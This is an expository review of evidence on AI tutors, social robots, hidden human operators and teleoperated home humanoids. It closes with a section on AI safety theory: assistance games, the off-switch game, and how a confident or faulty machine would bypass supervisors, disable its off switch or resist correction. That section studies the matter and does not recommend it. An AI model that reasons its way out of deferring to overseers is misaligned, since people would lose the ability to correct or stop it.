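An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that, during practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the third group and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the third group. If the third group had averaged 60 points, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed the harm, but *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) points out that its users learned no more than students with a textbook and notes.

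A company that reported only the practice scores could have presented either version as a great success. Students couldn't be relied on to notice the difference. Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about what they had learned.

The trial shows that unrestricted help can harm learning, but not that it always does. The sessions were short, and the model dates from 2023. In a 2026 experiment by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, students' scores on a knowledge test improved after they used AI for study and writing. The two results are compatible if students sometimes use a chatbot to understand a subject and sometimes to avoid thinking about it.

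Most developers have since adopted hints and guiding questions, but a tutor that won't give answers is easy to ignore. For *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their usual lessons, which in most schools included some practice software.

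Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low attribute this mainly to practice, since earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor had found similar gains per hour. Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills made more progress. Once the researchers accounted for that, students who chatted more did no better. This doesn't prove that the chats were useless, because more engaged students may differ in other ways.

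Records from the second year show that students used the tutor little. Although 96 percent sent it at least one message, the typical student consulted it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39 percent of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote to it.

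Students made little use of another AI tutoring program besides Khanmigo, according to a Stanford study described by LA School Report. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions. They mostly didn't ask for help, so a tutor that waits for questions will miss many of the students who need it.

One possible solution is to build the help into the exercise. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that students had to get three answers right in a row. The rule alone did not improve results on a later test. Combining it with AI help produced marginally significant gains, mostly on material the students had already practiced. This suggests that AI can add something to practice, but the evidence is weak.

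### AI tutors compared with human tutors

Results look much better when adults agree to spend an hour with the tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human tutors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The 2,383 participants were mostly students aged 18 to 23. They took a practice test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. The AI tutors worked without supervision and ran on 13 models, including several of the leading ones of mid-2026.

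Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutoring outperformed AI tutoring by only 0.58 points. The two met the study's standard for equivalence on the mathematical and verbal sections combined and on mathematics alone, but not on the verbal section alone.

The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents per session, compared with an assumed $75 for a human tutor. AI tutoring could therefore be worthwhile for people who can't afford a human tutor, even if it were somewhat less effective.

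The comparison has important gaps. No group spent the hour working through GRE problems alone, so some or all of the 6 points could have come from practice. The second test followed immediately, so it didn't measure what students remembered a month later. Handshake AI, which ran the recruitment platform, paid for the study. The researchers also excluded sessions in which students made little effort or often switched browser tabs, so the results describe fairly attentive students, whereas Khanmigo was used with whoever was in the remedial class.

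Expert tutors rated several models poorly for lesson planning and practice problems, but those models produced learning gains similar to those of human tutors. In mathematics, students who got faster replies sent more messages, solved more practice problems and learned more. These are associations, but they fit the evidence from Taipei and India that an effective tutor keeps students working.

The AI tutors worked from a list of the student's mistakes on the first test and the conversation as it developed, without an elaborate student model. This may be enough for one hour on a well-defined exam. Over a school year, a tutor would also have to keep track of what the student had learned and forgotten.

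### What the human tutors contributed

AI can also advise a human tutor instead of replacing one. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied an online mathematics service for US pupils, mostly from poorer families. The tutors could click a button during a chat to get suggested replies, which they could edit, regenerate or ignore. In a randomized trial, 783 tutors taught about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 6 over seven weeks in 2024.

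At the end of a lesson, pupils took a short test called an exit ticket. They passed 62 percent of the time when the tutor didn't have the tool and 66 percent when the tutor did. The pass rate rose most among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, from 56 to 65 percent. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often gave generic praise. Some tutors found its suggestions too advanced for the pupils and had to simplify them.

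Wang and colleagues estimate that giving tutors access to the tool raised the pass rate by 4 percentage points, and that using it raised the rate by 14. These figures imply that tutors used it in only about three sessions out of ten. The study found no significant effect on end-of-year mathematics scores, but it was poorly suited to measuring one because pupils often switched between tutors with and without the tool.

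*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested a larger role for the AI. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted every message, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 and 17 tutors in five UK secondary schools. When pupils got a question wrong, some received a written hint. Others chatted with either a human tutor or supervised LearnLM, and the platform chose between the two at random each time.

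Pupils corrected their mistake 93 percent of the time with supervised LearnLM, 91 percent when chatting with a human tutor and 65 percent with written hints. On the first question of the next topic, which was a harder test, they succeeded 66.2 percent of the time after supervised LearnLM, 60.7 percent after a human tutor and 56.2 percent after a hint. The 5.5-point difference between LearnLM and human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favor to 12.4 in LearnLM's.

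LearnLM started with a useful student model from the Eedi platform. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and its experts had linked wrong options to particular misconceptions, much as BUGGY linked wrong answers to faulty procedures. Eedi gave LearnLM the pupil's answer and the likely misconception. People had therefore done some of the work before the conversation started, as they had when teachers supplied GPT Tutor with common mistakes.

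People had quite different jobs in these trials, and the researchers compared the AI with different alternatives.

| Trial | What the AI did | What people contributed | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Gave answers or hints | Teachers taught the lesson and prepared material for GPT Tutor | Textbook and notes |
| Chung and colleagues | Gave hints and chose the difficulty of problems | Staff taught the course and checked the problems | The same chatbot with a fixed sequence |
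| Oreopoulos and Low | Offered hints beside the exercises | Teachers supervised the sessions | Usual remedial lessons |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Planned and taught the session | Nobody supervised the AI tutor | Human tutors, or unrelated videos |
| Wang and colleagues | Suggested replies to the tutor | Tutors ran the session and decided what to send | Human tutors without the tool |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Drafted every message | Experts checked each message before sending it | Human tutors alone, or written hints |

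In the UK trial, the tutors approved 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The most common small edit was to remove or change an emoji. In a later review of the messages they had changed, the tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful, but this review could have missed errors in the drafts they had approved.

About 44 percent of the other edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. About 20 percent changed the tone or added a personal touch. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions. Very few of the edits corrected the mathematics.

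This supports Kambhampati's view that working with people requires abilities that solving problems alone does not. LearnLM could give the answer and identify the likely misconception, but it needed help judging when a 14-year-old had had enough. Better memory and a better estimate of the pupil's mood might supply some of that judgment. But *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that studies of language-model tutors rarely test whether adapting to the individual student helps, and even more rarely test what students remember later.

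The number of edits also doesn't measure how much they helped. Deleting an emoji may have made no difference, while letting a frustrated pupil move on may have kept that pupil working for the rest of the lesson. The trial compared supervised LearnLM with human tutors but not with LearnLM alone. A third group that received LearnLM's drafts unedited would have shown how much of the pupils' progress depended on the tutors' changes.

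## Social robots: social skill and the hidden operator

A social robot interacts with people through speech, gaze and gesture, so it cannot do its job if they find it confusing or alarming and walk away. By contrast, a tutoring program that misjudges a pupil's patience can still teach something, because the exercises remain on the screen. Breazeal (2000), in an MIT thesis on the robot Kismet, wrote that having a human in the loop constrains how a social robot looks, moves and behaves, and how its sensors are arranged.

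Kismet, for example, had a camera in each eye, and the eyes turned towards whatever it was examining, because people judge what someone is attending to by looking at their eyes. On a robot built only to see, the cameras could go anywhere. Breazeal also gave Kismet large eyes and an infant's babble, because an adult face would have invited adult conversation, which it couldn't follow. People then tended to speak to it simply, as they would to a baby.

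### Kismet and Cog

Kismet was a robot head with 21 independent movements, 15 of them in facial features such as the eyebrows, ears and lips. Its behavior depended on three internal drives: to engage with people, to engage with toys and to rest. The control system acted to keep the level of each drive within a middle range.

When nobody was around, the social drive drifted out of that range. Kismet's vision system then gave faces more weight than toys, and the robot looked sad, which often brought someone over to play. If the person came too close or waved something too vigorously, the drive moved too far in the other direction. Kismet then looked upset and pulled back, and most people responded by giving it more room. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, also describes how the robot recognized the feeling a person meant to convey, such as approval, from their tone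 of voice.

This arrangement helped Kismet to see, because its cameras worked badly at very short range. A visitor who stepped back when it recoiled unknowingly improved the picture. Although the visitor was doing part of the robot's work, this was arguably not cheating, because Kismet's task was to keep an interaction going at a pace it could handle, and it obtained the help through its own behavior.

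Like ELIZA's users, Kismet's visitors probably read more into the machine than was there. Its user model covered little more than where people were, how they moved and how they sounded, and it did not estimate what they believed about it. But ELIZA's therapist script hid the program's failures, while Kismet's face displayed the state of its control system. Visitors were therefore right to back away when Kismet looked overwhelmed, though they might have been wrong to think it felt that way.

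Brian Scassellati, who worked in the same laboratory, wanted a robot to understand people as well as respond to them. In *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, he took two psychologists' accounts of how children acquire theory of mind and asked which parts an engineer could build. In Alan Leslie's account, children learn to handle physical forces, goals, and beliefs as three separate kinds of cause, each at a different age. Simon Baron-Cohen's account has four components. The first detects things that move as if they had goals, the second detects eyes and where they point, the third recognizes when two people are attending to the same thing, and the fourth represents beliefs.

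The early components need no concept of belief, so Scassellati could start with them on Cog, a robot with a head, arms and torso. To tell animate from inanimate motion, the system tracked moving objects and compared their paths with simple physical rules. A thrown ball follows a smooth curve unless something hits it, while a hand can stop in midair and reverse on its own. Once the system had classified something as animate, it could look for a face and estimate which way the head was pointing.

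Gaze following develops in stages too. Babies first learn to look towards the same side as an adult, then to pick out the right object along the adult's line of sight, and later to turn and look for things behind themselves. A robot at the first stage can already tell that a person is interested in something on the left of the table.

Cog did not get as far as the Sally-Anne test, which requires the last component. Scassellati replaced the vague question of whether a robot has theory of mind with several questions that experiments can answer separately. A robot that follows gaze perfectly but can't represent an outdated belief would be useful for handing over tools, but not for explaining a route to the rescue commander.

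### Two cups on a table

People also read intentions into a robot's arm movements. Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. The shortest path is almost straight ahead, so a person across the table can't tell at first which cup it is reaching for. If the hand starts by swinging out to the right, the person can tell sooner.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) gave these two kinds of movement different names. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and colleagues argued that the two can conflict, because predictability depends on inferring the movement from the goal and legibility on inferring the goal from the movement. Roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion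 would also be legible.

The mathematics starts from a cost, C, that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. The most predictable movement to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and predictability falls as the cost rises:

predictability = e^(−C)

For legibility, the robot has to estimate what the observer will conclude partway through. Let S be where the hand started, Q where it is now, and V(Q, G) the cost of the cheapest path from Q to a possible goal G. Then

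P(G | movement so far) is proportional to P(G) × e^(−V(Q, G)) / e^(−V(S, G))

where P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The fraction compares how costly the goal is from here with how costly it was from the start. A movement that has brought one cup much nearer, and the other only a little nearer, is evidence for the first.

Suppose the cups are 60 centimeters in front of the hand, one 10 centimeters to the left and one 10 to the right, and every 2 centimeters of extra path to a cup makes it less likely to be the target by a factor of e. After moving 20 centimeters forward on the straight line to the right-hand cup, the hand is 40.6 centimeters from that cup and 42.2 from the other. The 1.6-centimeter difference makes the right-hand cup e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely as the left-hand one, so the observer should give it a probability of 69 percent. If the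 hand has instead swung out over those 20 centimeters until it is directly in front of the right-hand cup, the distances are 40 and 44.7 centimeters and the probability is 91 percent. The detour adds only 1.5 centimeters to the path.

A movement's legibility is the average of this probability for the true goal over the whole movement, with earlier moments counting more. A robot can search for the most legible path.

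In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested the theory on 432 people recruited online, who watched slowed videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants knew the goal, imagined the path they expected, and rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. The theory's predictable path scored on average 0.8 points higher than its legible path. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the legible path got 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5.

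Both effects were small, and the first did not hold for HERB. People found its supposedly predictable path no more expected than the legible one. When the researchers asked five new people how they expected HERB to reach, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object, and another thought it would push against that object for support. The robot was optimizing its path by a criterion that its observers didn't have in mind. As with model reconciliation, the method depends on a good second-order model, and the one the researchers assumed fit the dot better than it fit HERB.

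A robot can also exaggerate too much. In a second experiment with a dot, 297 people each saw one of seven paths, from direct to extremely curved. A moderate curve made the goal clear sooner, but curving further didn't help more. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most extreme curve were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap how far a legible path may depart from the expected one.

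In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested legible motion with people who were working with a robot on a physical task, rather than watching a video. The results suggested that it improved their performance and made people more comfortable with the robot. Dragan applies the same mathematics to deception, in which a robot's movement suggests the wrong goal.

### The person behind the robot

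Many experiments on social robots have used a robot that was not acting by itself. In these Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden operator might choose the robot's words from a menu and turn its head while a participant talks to it. Microsoft's researchers used the method for office software, but it is especially useful in robotics. Building a robot that can hold a conversation may take years, and the method lets researchers test first whether people would like it.

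Freedman points out that researchers can learn from both people in such a study. They see how the participant treats the robot and what the participant expects of it. They also see what a person in the robot's position would do, and they can later use a record of the operator's choices as a benchmark for software. He also proposes replacing the operator gradually. In what he calls a "cyborg" study, an AI system takes over or advises on part of the job while a person still controls the rest, so researchers can find problems before the whole robot is finished. But an operator told to follow the AI might carry out a harmful suggestion, and one free to ignore it might spoil the test.

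In 2012 Laurel Riek reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments on human-robot interaction published between 2001 and 2011. About 72 percent had the operator handle speech. About 90 percent restricted what the operator could make the robot say or do, but only 11 percent restricted what the operator could recognize. Fewer than 4 percent reported measuring the operator's mistakes, and about 5 percent reported training the operator.

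The gap between the second and third of those figures is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build the robot later. Even an operator limited to 20 phrases, who may seem like a realistic stand-in for a simple machine, understands a mumbling child, notices sarcasm and knows when somebody is about to speak. If speech recognition software got one sentence in ten wrong, it would get through a ten-sentence conversation without an error only about 35 percent of the time, while the hidden operator might hardly ever fail. Participants' trust in the "robot" may then depend on a skill the finished robot won't have.

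The method is sound for some claims but not others. Researchers can use a hidden operator to test whether older people prefer a cheerful or a neutral voice for medicine reminders, provided that the robot is operated equally well with both voices and participants later learn the truth. The same study can't show whether the robot could remind people on its own. A report is also misleading if it describes the robot as responding to patients and mentions the operator only in the methods section, since journalists and investors may never read that far.

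### Evidence that people benefit

The best-known home study of a social robot had no hidden operator. In a 2018 study, Scassellati and colleagues placed an autonomous robot with 12 autistic children and their families for a month. Each child and a caregiver played social games with it for about half an hour a day. The robot looked at the person it was addressing and at the objects in the game to model eye contact and shared attention, which the children found difficult. Its software adjusted the games to each child's progress.

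By the end of the month, the children were better at joint attention (looking where someone else looks or points) with an adult, even when the robot was absent. Caregivers also reported that the children communicated more. But the study had only 12 children and no comparison group. The researchers had tested the children a month before the robot arrived, which makes ordinary development a less likely explanation, but half an hour a day of games with a parent might have helped without a robot. They tested the children again a month after the robot left, but the study was too limited to establish whether the gains last.

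Experiments with robot tutors have separated the robot's effect from the lesson's more carefully. In 2012 Daniel Leyzberg and colleagues gave 100 adults a series of logic puzzles. One group got no advice, one got random advice from a robot, and three got advice suited to their play, from a voice alone, a video of the robot or the robot itself. When people repeated a puzzle, those with the robot in the room improved their time the most. In a 2014 experiment with 80 people, Leyzberg and colleagues found that personalized help had an advantage of about one standard deviation over non-personalized help. That is a large effect for a simple user model, although the lessons were short and used only one type of puzzle.

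In 2018, Tony Belpaeme and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on social robots in education. On average, the robots improved learning by about 0.70 standard deviations, and attitudes and motivation by somewhat less. The reviewers concluded that robots had matched human tutors on restricted tasks, largely because they are physically present. The average looks similar to VanLehn's 0.76 for step-based software, so it gives no reason to think a body makes a better tutor. The two reviews are not strictly comparable, because they cover different subjects, ages and comparison groups.

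A larger trial soon cast doubt on the importance of physical presence, at least for teaching vocabulary. In 2019 Paul Vogt and colleagues reported on nearly 200 five-year-olds in the Netherlands who had seven English lessons. Some learned with a robot and a tablet, others with only the tablet. Both groups learned words and still knew many of them weeks later, but the robot brought no measurable advantage. The tablet already displayed the objects and took the children's answers, so the robot may have had little to add. A robot should matter more when the lesson itself is social, as it was for the autistic children.

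Newer trials use robots that talk using language models. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 such studies, most from 2024 and 2025. Some took place in homes, classrooms and care centers, but the review concludes that most of the evidence still consists of snapshots. A brief visit mostly captures the period when a robot is new and interesting, so it cannot show whether a family will still be talking to the robot in a year, or whether anybody will be better off.

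One exception, by Hsu and colleagues, followed people living with dementia for three years, during which the robot moved from operator control to autonomous conversation using GPT. Wang and colleagues also cite this work for the risk that vulnerable people come to depend on a robot emotionally and suffer when it is taken away. Anyone planning a trial of a companion robot therefore has to plan for the end of the trial.

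### What language models changed

Kismet could respond to the tone of a sentence but not its meaning. Robots in the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed can hold unscripted conversations, turn a spoken request into a sequence of actions, remember earlier meetings and accept corrections in ordinary words. Some use a language model as a ready-made model of people, to predict what a person in a given situation would think. Their designers thus get roughly the last component in Baron-Cohen's account without building the first three.

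The earlier components have become the weak point. To know when to speak, a robot has to pick up on glances, short pauses and fillers such as "um", and the review reports that robots still handle these poorly. They also respond slowly and misjudge humor. When several people are present, a robot may not be able to tell whether someone is speaking to it or to a neighbor. If someone tells a joke with an angry face, the robot gets conflicting signals and has no good way to choose between them. Wang and colleagues ran their search in July 2025, so newer models may do better, but a more capable language model helps only if the robot notices the pause or the glance.

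A language model's fluent speech can raise people's expectations of a robot and give them a less accurate idea of what it can do. Someone who has just had an intelligent conversation with it will reasonably expect it to carry a cup with equal skill. The review describes robots that speak well but move clumsily, and a tendency to trust them too much. Kismet's infant face, by contrast, kept expectations low.

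Language models have also changed the hidden operator's job. In one study in the review, GPT-3 replaced the operator because a human might bring their own expectations. In others, the operator stayed to approve the model's replies before the robot spoke, or to step in when a conversation broke down. A robot can therefore sound far more independent than a 2010 model while a person still checks every sentence. Wang and colleagues classify the robots as teleoperated, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, and describe semi-autonomy as a practical way to limit failures.

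How much a person has to contribute also depends on the task. In *Navigating Task Complexity*, a master's thesis at Delft, Dicke (2026) had 226 people with no experience of prompting robots write instructions for navigation tasks. On the simplest task, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which answers without reasoning first, tended to head for the goal and risk collisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons first, kept more strictly to the safety rules and was more likely to refuse than to produce an unsafe plan. It could plan easy routes when told only the goal, but on harder ones people had to do much of the planning themselves and describe the route in detail. Both models are now old, so the level of difficulty at which people have to take over has probably changed.

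### Humanoids with remote operators

The hidden operator has become a commercial service. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. The Wall Street Journal tried it for a day at the company's headquarters. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, a person in a virtual reality headset controlled the robot for every task. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, adds that even with this help the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

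1X is open about the operator. NEO is meant to do simple chores by itself. For anything it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in Expert Mode, in which an employee in the United States sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. The employee can connect only if the owner allows it, and lights around the robot's ears change color during the session. The company promises to blur people in the video and to keep the robot out of rooms that the owner has put off limits. SMARTmania notes that letters on the table remain readable when faces are blurred, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter.

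This makes NEO different from the Mechanical Turk, at least for its owner. SMARTmania contrasts it with Tesla's demonstration of its Optimus robots in October 2024, where people remotely controlled part of what the robots did among the guests and Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. Companies often don't tell viewers of promotional videos whether a robot is remotely controlled, either. In October 2026, the small website Token Runner tried to check ten videos from humanoid makers for *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Three, all from one company, were labeled as showing an autonomous robot, one was partly labeled, five had no label, and one could not be checked. The sample is small and shows only what companies disclosed, not how the robots were controlled. Still, a label is easy to add, and viewers have no other way to tell whether a person is controlling the robot.

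1X presents the operators as temporary. The company records how they move the robot through chores in real homes during each session, and uses the recordings to train its AI model. The plan is reasonable, since Wang and colleagues describe teleoperation as an important source of data for robots that learn by imitation. Homes are also better than a laboratory for collecting this data, because each one has different objects in different places. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has described the first sales as a kind of social contract in which early buyers supply the data, though the company says the robot also works for people who refuse. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Chinese company Unitree has made customers a similar offer.

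According to TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero*, the programmer John Carmack thinks it would be more accurate to call robots like NEO remotely guided household services until they are really independent. Børnich had said that NEO would do most tasks autonomously in 2026, with uneven quality at first. In July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's sensitive new hands still needed reliable autonomy before they could handle everyday chores. In late October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра still described NEO as a robot on sale that works under an operator's control (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). Carmack's description was fair a year after orders opened, but a year is too short to conclude that the training has failed.

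1X has a strong financial reason to make its robot less dependent on operators. A Waymo assistant can serve many cars, but an operator in a headset can steer only one robot at a time. If an operator cost $20 an hour, 25 hours of sessions a month would use up the $499 monthly subscription. That pressure would weaken if 1X hired operators in a country with much lower wages, or if owners settled for a robot that did a few chores alone and an occasional hour with an operator. Cruise stopped worrying about human help once it was cheap enough, and a household robot company could do the same.

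Operator hours alone would not show whether NEO had learned, since they could fall because owners tired of booking sessions, or rise because the robot had mastered the easy chores and people were asking for harder ones. A better test would keep the chores fixed, use homes that contributed no training data, disconnect the operator, and repeat the trial every few months. None of the makers appears to have published such a test.

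Such a test should include the people who live there. A recording of an operator folding towels captures the arm movements, but it may not capture why the operator first waited for a baby to fall asleep, or left alone a pile that someone was still sorting. A robot could learn to fold perfectly from thousands of these sessions and still need a person to tell it when to fold.

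## The view that learning what people want makes AI safe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the key to making AI safe is for machines to be uncertain about what people want. He argues that this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask people, to defer to them, and to let them switch it off. For example, a household robot that can fold towels but doesn't know when to fold them could ask.

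Russell contrasts this with the usual approach, in which designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. If they leave something out, a more capable machine will do more damage. It will also have a reason to resist correction because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch if it calculated that it couldn't fetch anything while off, even if it had no instinct for self-preservation.

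In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes three principles: the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its evidence about them should ultimately come from what people do. Under these principles, a user model makes the machine safer as well as more convenient, provided that the model represents how uncertain the machine is about what the user wants.

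### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed this idea mathematically. Researchers now call their model an assistance game, in which a machine serves a person's goal without fully knowing it and must learn about it from the person. The game specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and how those actions change the world. It also specifies a reward, which depends on what happens and on a quantity θ that describes the person's goal. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

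A robot can share a person's reward without sharing that person's tastes. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to help that person get coffee, without wanting any for itself.

The game gives the person a reason to teach the machine what they want. In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the machine might take this as a strong preference and make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the machine can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later.

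Programs that infer goals by watching an expert usually assume that the expert acts as if no machine were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best way for the two to work together.

Assistance games are hard to solve, because the machine has to plan for everything it might later believe about the person. For years researchers could solve only small ones. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build in Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10^400 goals. People needed fewer actions to finish a building with its help. This is evidence that the approach can produce useful assistants, but the argument that it produces safe ones still rests mainly on theory.

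### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the safety argument to one decision. A machine considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −3 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the person knows whether the action is good and never errs, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, because the person stops the machine only when the action would do harm.

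This machine waits because the person's decision carries information about the person's goal, which a power cut would not. It has no separate instruction to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

### How deference disappears

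Now suppose the machine has learned more and gives the action a 0.9 chance of being good. Acting at once is worth 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. Waiting for an unerring person is worth 1.8, so the advantage of waiting has fallen from 1.2 to 0.3. Real people also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 3 × e = 1.8 − 2.1e

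This is more than 1.5 only if e is below 1/7. The more confident the machine is, the fewer errors it will tolerate.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an unerring person | Waiting pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 time in 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 time in 7 |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1 time in 67 |

The game also has no penalty for taking up the person's attention. If asking carried a penalty of 0.05, a machine that was 99 percent confident would not ask, even if the person never made mistakes.

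Sometimes a machine should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But the machine would use the same calculation to decide whether to defer to an adult supervisor, so if it overestimated its own knowledge or underestimated the supervisor's, it would ignore the supervisor too.

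Whether the machine defers depends on the type of error its supervisor makes as well as the error rate. Suppose the same machine, with 0.9 confidence, has a cautious supervisor who stops every harmful action but also blocks one good action in five. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44, less than the 1.5 from acting without waiting, so the machine would bypass this supervisor. A careless supervisor never blocks a good action but misses half of the harmful ones. Waiting is now worth 1.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.65, so the machine would defer to this supervisor, even though the cautious one prevents more harm.

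Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions behind their calculation typically unrealistic, and works out what the machine will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. This makes the mathematics more general, but someone still has to choose the pattern of error for the machine's model, and that choice partly determines when the machine may ignore people.

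Designers could deliberately keep the machine uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that uncertainty about what people want makes a machine defer only temporarily, a problem he calls fully updated deference. An uncertain machine defers because it can learn something from the person. Once it has learned all it can, it has already accounted for the person's likely objections, so it learns nothing new from an order to stop. It then acts on its own best estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a machine with other ways to learn about the goal might disable its off switch, gather that information, and only then decide whether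 to act.

A machine may not even have to finish learning. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study cases where the machine and the person each know something the other doesn't. In their example, a machine has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code is the old or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

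| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the machine asks only about modern code and runs old code without asking, since the worst result of running old code is −1. That policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So under the best policy, the machine acts without asking a perfectly rational user half of the time.

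The obvious remedy is for the machine to tell the user which code it has, so that the user can refuse both bad combinations. This would raise the value to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. But in some games, giving the person more information, or allowing only a limited message, makes the machine defer less. They also prove that a machine that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer, which is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

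A defender of Russell's view can reply that the person gains in all these games. The user with the file-deleting machine gets 7/4 instead of 1, and a machine that knows what someone wants does that person no harm by declining to stop. This is a good answer as long as the machine's beliefs are sound, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which those beliefs are wrong.

### When the machine's model is wrong

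*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely goals the person has. One machine in ten has a plus in its code where there should be a minus, so it calculates the −50 as +54. The faulty machine always takes the risky action, and learning about the person's goal can't correct this, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1.

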